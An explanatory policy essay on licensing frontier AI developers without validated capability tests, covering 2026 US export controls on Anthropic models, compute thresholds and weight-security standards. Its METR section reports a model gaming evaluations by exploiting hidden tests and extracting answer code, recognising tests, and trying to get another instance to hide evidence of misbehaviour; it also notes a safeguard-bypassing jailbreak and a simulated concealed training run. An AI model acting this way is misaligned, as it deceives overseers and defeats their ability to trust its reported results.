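# Licensing criteria for frontier AI that do not depend on validated capability tests

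## Why look for license conditions that need no capability test?

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Licensing is the strictest way for governments to regulate the companies that build these models, short of a ban. Under a licensing law, a developer needs the government's permission to train, use or release certain models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a licensing agency to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and the idea has been debated since.

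Licensing requires a developer to get an official's approval before it acts. People often confuse it with milder instruments that have no such requirement. Under registration, a developer tells an authority that it exists and what it is building, then goes ahead. Disclosure rules require it to publish or hand over documents, such as a safety plan or test results, but nobody has to approve them. Liability leaves the developer free to act and makes it pay afterwards if harm follows and a court holds it responsible. Requiring approval first is appealing where the harm might be too large for any company to pay for, but it creates a problem because an official needs a reason to refuse a license.

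### Triggers and conditions

A licensing law has to set a trigger, which is the fact that decides who needs a license, and license conditions, which are what an applicant must show to get or keep one. For driving, the trigger is taking a motor vehicle onto a public road, and the conditions include passing a test and seeing well enough to read a number plate.

In AI policy, it is easy to confuse a license's trigger, which determines who needs one, with its conditions, which determine what the applicant must prove. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. That argument concerns the trigger, and one could accept it in full without having a view on what a large developer ought to prove. Lawmakers also mostly use training compute, the total number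 of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a trigger. The objection that compute doesn't measure danger is serious when compute is a condition, but much weaker when it is a trigger, since a trigger only has to identify the firms worth questioning.

Most people imagine an AI license as depending on a capability test, which evaluates what a model can do, especially what dangerous things it could do. The developer may sell the model only if it passes. This would be a good system if the tests were reliable enough to support that decision.

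### What it would take to validate a test

A capability test is validated once somebody has shown that its scores predict the real-world outcome the regulator wants to judge, which for a license is serious harm. In outline, researchers would define the harm precisely enough to count cases of it, score a good number of models before release, and record which of them contributed to harm once in use. They would then check that the scores separate the harmful models from the harmless ones, using models that played no part in designing the test. Only then could anyone base a pass mark on evidence of how many dangerous models it would let through and how many harmless ones it would stop.

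Insurers can estimate how likely drivers are to crash because crashes are common and the records go back decades. Nobody has made comparable estimates for frontier models, and more effort would not remove all the obstacles. Licenses are meant to prevent harms that regulators hope never to see even once. New models replace old ones within months. Whether a model does damage also depends on its safeguards, its users and the software around it, as well as its abilities.

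A fairer standard is that a test reliably measure the capability itself, regardless of what the capability leads to. Evidence from 2026 indicates that the leading tests have trouble meeting even this standard.

The clearest case comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same test harness. In one task it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

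| How METR scored the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, for the same model on the same set of tasks. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the numbers robust, and adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

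METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-run trend. That judgment may well be sound, but a regulator could not present it as a test result to a company it had just refused a license.

The suite also can't reliably measure the most capable models. METR released this version in January 2026, and by May it had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to the news site The Decoder, so measurements in that range are unstable. The suite was therefore useful for measuring the best models for only a little over three months. A law that used it to set the pass mark for a license would have been out of date before the first applications arrived.

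Some models can also recognize when they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, a clean result might mean that it is safe or only that it behaves well when tested. METR warned that if later models show much less bad behavior, that could be a reason for more worry, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional testing before release cannot settle the question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

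Limited independence is a further weakness. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

Regulators should not ignore capability tests, which rank models roughly and turn up surprises. But the tests cannot yet justify refusing a license by themselves. OpenAI conceded much the same in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

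### June 2026

Officials have already tried to control a model's release without validated criteria. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusual skill at exploiting software flaws. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a release and no threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

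On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order therefore has a trigger that relies on a classified test, but no license conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, and agencies were due to settle the definition by August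 1. Legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, suggested that participation might prove close to mandatory in practice because companies that stayed out could face scrutiny.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, on June 9. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any foreign national anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or face criminal and civil penalties. This was a license requirement in the strict sense, though for only one company, and it came ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.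 The company saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone.

The government gave three reasons for the restrictions, in different places. The first was about who might get the models. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy them. Bloomberg, reading the same letter, found that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws he cited. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger but gave no facts to show that it was near. The second reason was about the model. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards and would give users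 abilities like those of Mythos. The third was about the company's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter contained no specifics, that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, could do the same. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Someone close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. The administration's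 condition for lifting the ban was a fix for the jailbreak. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #173*, thought this condition impossible to meet, because a model that is good at writing secure code is also good at finding insecure code.

These claims come from an interested party and its sympathizers, and the government had a case for moving fast. If a bypass did unlock dangerous abilities, waiting would have been harmful, and publishing the details would have helped people who wanted to misuse the model. But if Anthropic's account of the testing is right, the government took part in long pre-release tests, allowed the release, and then reversed itself within three days because of one reported jailbreak. In that case, the reversal was not based on what the tests had measured.

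Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In his post, as Gold quotes it, he did not mention any standard that the model had met.

Something similar had meanwhile happened to OpenAI. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to Gold, the White House made the request because of the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI judged that the strongest version, Sol, did not cross the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework, because it had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but had not built a complete working attack without help. OpenAI complied with the request but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

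The same day, Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had created a de facto licensing regime in which "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and he meant to include the administration. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he adds that developers recoup much of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of unexplained delay shortens that period. Ball has an interest here, since he has announced that he is joining OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). But the journalist Lee described the situation in the same terms in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), and nothing the government published in June contradicts the complaint.

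### The arbitrariness objection and four questions

Ball's complaint reflects a more general one, the arbitrariness objection, which holds that a regulator without validated criteria can give no good reason for licensing one developer or model and refusing another. Neel Guha and co-authors have raised a different doubt, about whether regulators have the technical and institutional means to run a licensing scheme at all.

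The objection is broader than Ball's point. The government could have answered Ball by publishing its requirements, even silly ones. But a published rule that only companies with blue logos may release models would still be arbitrary. So "arbitrary" covers several faults, and a criterion can have one without the others. Four questions distinguish these faults.

1. **Is the criterion known in advance?** A security standard that applicants can read a year before they apply passes; the standard that Fable 5 failed on June 12 does not, since Anthropic learned of it after the launch.
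2. **Is it applied alike to like cases?** If GPT-5.5 really could find the same flaws as Fable 5, then pulling one and leaving the other on sale fails.
3. **Is it connected to the harm?** A rule about locking up a model's files bears on theft; a rule about where the company has its headquarters probably bears on nothing.
4. **Is there a reason for the level at which it is set?** A regulator that demands fifty safety engineers should be able to explain why twenty would be too few.

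A validated capability test with a published pass mark would do well on all four, which is why it is attractive. With existing tests, a regulator can easily meet the first two by announcing a benchmark and running every model through it. It can't meet the other two, because nobody has shown how the score relates to harm, so nobody can justify setting the pass mark at one score rather than another.

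METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests where else to look. Facts about OpenAI reassured METR about the risk of catastrophic misalignment. OpenAI did not train the model against the model's recorded reasoning (which might have taught it to hide its intentions), it monitored internal use closely enough to catch incidents, and it told METR about them. A regulator could check facts of that kind without scoring the model. The resulting license conditions could be input-based, covering the compute, money, security and people that go into development, or process-based, covering the developer's risk procedures, records, reporting and decision rules. It is much less obvious whether such conditions do any better on the last two questions.

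### The law in December 2026

Existing laws already impose many duties that could become license conditions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require covered developers to register. According to Mondaq (2026), Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, with S.B. 315, and all three states use computing-power thresholds to decide which models they cover. None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model.

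There is no general federal license either. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed disclosure and third-party audits. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by December 1 one of the draft's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, was reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits where AI systems help to build their successors. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and it is still unclear what any AI legislation will contain. The executive branch does have the export-control statute that Lutnick invoked in June. Lawyers doubt that it covers models customers use remotely, and the Anthropic episode ended without a court ruling on the question.

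A legislature that wanted to license frontier AI but did not trust capability tests could use six kinds of condition. It could set thresholds for compute or spending, which usually serve as triggers but might do more. It could require the developer to secure its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against copying. It could assess the developer's fitness and past record, or its ability to detect and report incidents. It could also require a minimum number of safety staff or a documented process for managing risk.

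## What can a compute or spending threshold decide?

Compute and spending are the easiest facts about a developer to write into law, because a regulator can check them with hardware records, invoices and arithmetic.

### How to count training compute

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Anyone who knows what hardware a developer used can find the total by multiplying four quantities:

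*training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds of training*

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips at 40% utilization. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six times a threshold of 10^25 and 60% of a threshold of 10^26. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilization, but a wrong guess would not matter much here, because the run would reach 10^26 only if utilization were above 64%.

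An inspector can also estimate training compute from the model instead of the machines. Training takes about six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) for every token, or fragment of a word, that the model reads. A model with 400 billion parameters that reads 25 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP too. If the two methods give very different answers for the same model, the information behind at least one of them is incomplete.

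### The lines now in law

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of such models have extra duties related to systemic risk. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

California, New York and Illinois set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and add a test of company size. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer, but the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois statute, SB 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's amended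 RAISE Act.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' thresholds "materially identical", but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an additional New York requirement of more than $100 million in compute costs. If Skadden is right, the difference will grow as chips get cheaper. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP on the chips in the example costs about $140 million and meets both the compute and cost thresholds. At $1, it costs $70 million and meets only the compute threshold.

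LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of the EU's compute threshold among the year's priorities. By April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported then that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, which was based on the technology of 2023. Amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, but they postponed duties for high-risk systems and not those for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Act obliges the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" but sets no date or formula.

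### Why lawmakers reach for compute

A law that requires a license before training must rely on something that can be known before training. Capability tests can't be used because there is no model to test yet, but a developer already knows roughly how much compute the run will use, because it has to arrange chips and power well ahead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, lists this as one of six advantages of compute. The other five are that nobody can train a model without it, that it is a number and not a judgment, that regulators can verify it afterwards, that it corresponds roughly to performance, and that its cost keeps small firms and universities outside the rule.

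Large runs are also hard to hide. The 20,000 chips in the example would draw about 20 megawatts. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) concluded that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

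Models trained with more compute do better on average, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Individual skills are harder to predict. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when the scores jumped. Other researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. On either view, a regulator can expect a model trained with more compute to be better, but can't tell from compute alone which model will be the first to help somebody build a weapon.

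Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a specialized model is. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, and had it search for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands of them in less than six hours. Such models can need so little compute that no practical general threshold would cover them. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, addressed this with a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

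Still, a law has to pick out some models or developers for attention. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024, after California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold, that without one regulators would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which would hurt startups most. The article proposed using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide which ones to restrict. A regulator without validated tests can adopt only the first half of that proposal.

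### Capability below the line

A developer can make a model more capable without adding much to its training compute. Fine-tuning gives an existing model a short round of extra training. Distillation trains a small model on a large model's answers, so the small model picks up abilities that came from the large model's training compute. Inference scaling lets a finished model work longer on each question, through long chains of reasoning or by producing many answers and keeping the best, and it uses no extra training compute.

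Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that spends more compute on each answer. The hundredfold gap is illustrative, not measured, but there is similar evidence from real models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, and think it unlikely that its training passed 10^26 FLOP.

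OpenAI's larger models raise the same difficulty. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Epoch AI, an outside research group, estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the run in the example. If that is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 fell below the threshold that California enacted the following month. A developer could be subject to the law because of an older, larger model while its best model fell outside the legal definition.

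The Illinois General Assembly closed part of this gap by counting any compute a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes to an earlier model. That matters because reinforcement learning has taken up a growing share of training. The legislature's definition doesn't mention the compute that a larger model uses to write training examples, or any compute used after training.

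Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a statute has to settle:

- If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the lost work count?
- If a model goes on learning after release, is all of its use "training"?
- If a model above the line discovers a more efficient design, does the next model, which needs far less compute, inherit the first one's status?

Each of these questions has more than one sensible answer. California, New York and Illinois could use the same wording and still answer them differently, and a developer near the threshold has an incentive to prefer the answers that keep it below.

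### Hiding a run

The regulator also has to know that the reported figure is true. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all relied on figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical check.

Cloud companies' billing records come closest to a check that works today. They already show which chips a customer used and for how long, which is most of what an inspector needs to calculate the compute used. But they do not cover developers that own their data centers, and a customer can split a run among several providers. Software that monitors power and network use has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Tamper-resistant chips that counted their own operations would be much better. Ansari cites an estimate that they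 would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become common enough to matter.

A developer might go further and hide its hardware. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer that spreads a training run over many small sites instead of using one visible data center. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants strict international limits on AI.

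In ordinary training, chips exchange results constantly over links thousands of times faster than home internet. The simulated developer uses the DiLoCo family of methods, which needs much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of steps, then sends the other sites a compressed record of the changes. Every site applies the average of these changes to its copy before training resumes. Rahman limited each site to the computing power of 16 H100 chips, because the strictest proposal in the literature would require registration of anything larger. Each site had a 100-megabit internet connection, and the developer had up to two years.

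| Training compute | Line it reaches | Hidden sites | Cost of hardware | Compute that would give an equally good model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | strictest proposed treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column matters as much as the cost. Copies that train separately diverge, so averaging them wastes some of the work. The limited memory at each site also forces the developer to train too small a model for too long. At 10^26, the developer spends $3.8 billion on hardware for a model that a normal data center could match with about a fifth of the compute.

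These results are extrapolations. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the amount in the last row. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text to train on, which is doubtful for the largest runs. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

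Splitting up a run does not bring it under a legal threshold, because the law counts operations wherever they happen. The developer in the simulation is therefore breaking the law and hoping that nobody notices. Transformer's article argued that a company was unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That seems right for a company with customers, investors and employees who might report it, especially if it could lose its license. The argument is weaker for a group that needs only $31 million or has a foreign government behind it. The remedies Rahman favors suit such groups: a registry of chips, limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters, rewards for whistleblowers, and ordinary police and intelligence work. Restricting internet speeds would achieve little.

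### Triggering on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of the counting by applying the threshold to the developer instead of the model. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and don't defend it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that frontier developers are more like banks than drug makers, because they change their models constantly and run them as a service. A drug does not usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for regulators to approve each drug. A bank's products can turn risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A company trigger also covers dangers that don't come from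 any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or an employee sabotaging the monitoring systems. The list of companies at the frontier also changes more slowly than the list of models, so the law should need fewer updates.

They also warn against a trigger based on dangerous abilities, because a developer regulated only after finding such an ability would have a reason not to look for it. Thresholds based on compute or company size don't create that incentive.

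The obvious way around a spending trigger is to divide the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and that so few firms are at the frontier that the trick would be easy to spot. This is convincing. But they concede that they have no very good answer to a second problem, that dangerous abilities may spread to firms that spend far less than $1 billion. Distillation makes this problem worse because it lets a firm copy much of what a richer one paid to discover.

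A spending trigger also needs definitions. In the sample statute, the spending must go toward models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A large technology company would have to decide how much of its work on chips, data centers and consumer products fits that description, and its decision could be disputed. Revenue is much easier to verify, but it is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing would not count as a large developer in any of the three states.

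How a law combines compute and spending thresholds may matter more than where it sets them. The states impose their heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A rich company that kept every model below 10^26 would avoid those duties, however capable its models were. If exceeding either a compute or a spending threshold were enough, that company would need a license, and so would a small firm that trained an enormous model. The second design looks better for a trigger, since a developer would escape only if both tests missed it.

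### Trigger, condition or ceiling

A compute threshold can trigger a license requirement, be one of the license's conditions, or set a ceiling that nobody may exceed. The reasons that would justify using it as a trigger are not enough to justify using it as a ceiling.

A threshold used as a trigger needs the least justification because it only picks out developers to question. If it is too low, some developers apply for licenses they shouldn't need and officials waste time on their applications. If it is too high, the regulator misses a developer it should have questioned. The regulator can defend the level by explaining that it wants to examine the leading developers, has staff for about ten, and chose a threshold that picks out about ten.

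That reason won't hold for long. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Whether to raise the threshold in response depends on its purpose. According to Ansari's hardware paper, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, so a threshold meant to catch only the leaders should rise fourfold every year. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, by a factor of three each year in the estimate Rahman uses. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should therefore fall to a third of its level each year. Two thresholds that both started at 10^26 would be 1.6 × 10^27 and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, nearly 150 times apart. A legislature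 can't tell whether its threshold has become too high or too low until it decides which of the two it wants.

Compute makes a poor license condition. An applicant could show that it trained its model with less compute than the limit, but as o3-mini suggests, that would not show that the model was safe. The applicant could meet the condition only by training a smaller model. A minimum level of spending on safety would at least reward useful work, but companies could meet much of it by relabeling existing work as safety work.

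One compute condition that makes sense is to license a run only up to the size the applicant declares. The regulator would then need no theory about how much compute is dangerous, because the applicant would choose the number. The limit would be worth enforcing because the regulator would have reviewed the applicant's security and plans for a run of, say, 6 × 10^25 operations, not one ten times as large. Several of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would enforce licenses through hardware, with chips that run only while they hold a valid, time-limited permit. Until such chips are in general use, an inspector would have to compare the declaration with billing and hardware records.

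A ceiling needs the most justification because it forbids a run no matter what the developer can show about its precautions. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI internationally, four of which give figures for training compute.

| Proposal | Permission or monitoring required above | Forbidden above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 (monitoring) | 10^24 |
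| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 (license) | 10^27 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 (license) | 10^27 |

The strictest ceiling is a thousand times lower than the loosest. The example run of 6 × 10^25 would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a license under the other two. European law would presume that the resulting model posed a systemic risk, while the three American states would not count it as a frontier model.

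The proposed thresholds differ partly because their proponents have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress at the frontier, and a threshold above today's largest models would not do that. But nobody has found a level of compute at which danger begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no research singles out models trained with more than 10^26 operations as especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended that figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Such a rough threshold is a fair reason to ask a developer questions but a weak reason to forbid it to proceed.

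Ease of enforcement is another reason to choose one ceiling over another. Satellites can reliably find installations of about 10,000 H100 chips or more. At 40% utilization, 10,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^26 in under ten months, but would take eight years to reach 10^27. Inspectors could therefore enforce a ceiling of 10^27 largely by satellite. A ceiling of 10^24 would be much harder to enforce, because a hundred chips could pass it in under ten months and would fit in a 12-meter container with no unusual cooling equipment outside.

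Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into supervising known data centers, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the ceiling falls. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest could probably be traced too. That would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, fifty times as many as the run in the example uses.

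## Can a license require that model weights be secured?

A compute threshold governs who may train a powerful model, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without training it, using far fewer chips than the thousands that training required. The license would still bind the developer, but the thief would have the model without one.

### What a thief gets

Developers control their models mostly by keeping them on computers they manage. Customers send questions and get answers, so the developer can filter both, watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faults. When Lutnick's letter arrived in June, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because its customers had no copies. None of these controls work on a stolen copy. The thief doesn't install the filters, and a little extra training can stop the model from refusing requests.

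The most widely used analysis of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organization RAND. They found that a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use the model. RAND estimated that the computing power then cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief might be able to infer the architecture, the design that the weights fit into, from the weights themselves. RAND counted at least one case, and perhaps two, in which a leading model had already leaked and could not be recalled.

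Securing weights closes the quickest route to a dangerous model, but a rival could still build one more slowly by stealing a developer's methods or distilling its model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the methods that make models better, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of them could leak in a brief conversation, so a developer can't secure them all in one place. Distillation requires only the model's answers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that US officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of copying American models this way, though nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from it.

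### RAND's five levels

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on five classes of attacker, which Nevo and colleagues sorted by resources and skill. They also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover, and used interviews with 32 experts to estimate how likely each class was to succeed with each method. They generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL4 has also taken every measure in the first three.

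| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, every copy tracked, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through a restricted interface, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
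| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 slows theft but does not make it impossible. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the 400-billion-parameter model from the compute example fill 800 gigabytes, which a thief could copy over a 100-megabit connection in about 18 hours. If the hardware allows only one megabit per second, copying takes 74 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, would cut this to under three weeks.

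The same limit also slows honest users. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens each second, enough for about a thousand people to read answers at the same time. That would suit a research team but not a company with millions of customers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it.

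The experts RAND consulted agreed closely about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mostly over details at SL3. Above that they disagreed fundamentally. Some believed SL3 would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It also described its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a regulator could not have copied them into a license as they stood.

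### Draft standards in 2026

Two projects have since produced something closer to a rulebook. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls adapted from the US government's standard catalog of security measures. They address the 31 attack methods that RAND considers most feasible, and a developer could put them in place over six to 12 months.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a preliminary draft standard for the highest security level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier developers. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. It proposes a network with no outside connection, with the weights kept in "weight enclaves", each within a single building, where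 only approved and signed software runs. A physical limit restricts the data leaving an enclave, and staff must carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and they must work in pairs.

The task force hopes to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to get there. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that they don't know whether private background checks can be good enough, whether anyone can reliably find attacks hidden in training data, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also fall short, because some of their protections depend on the server's main processor.

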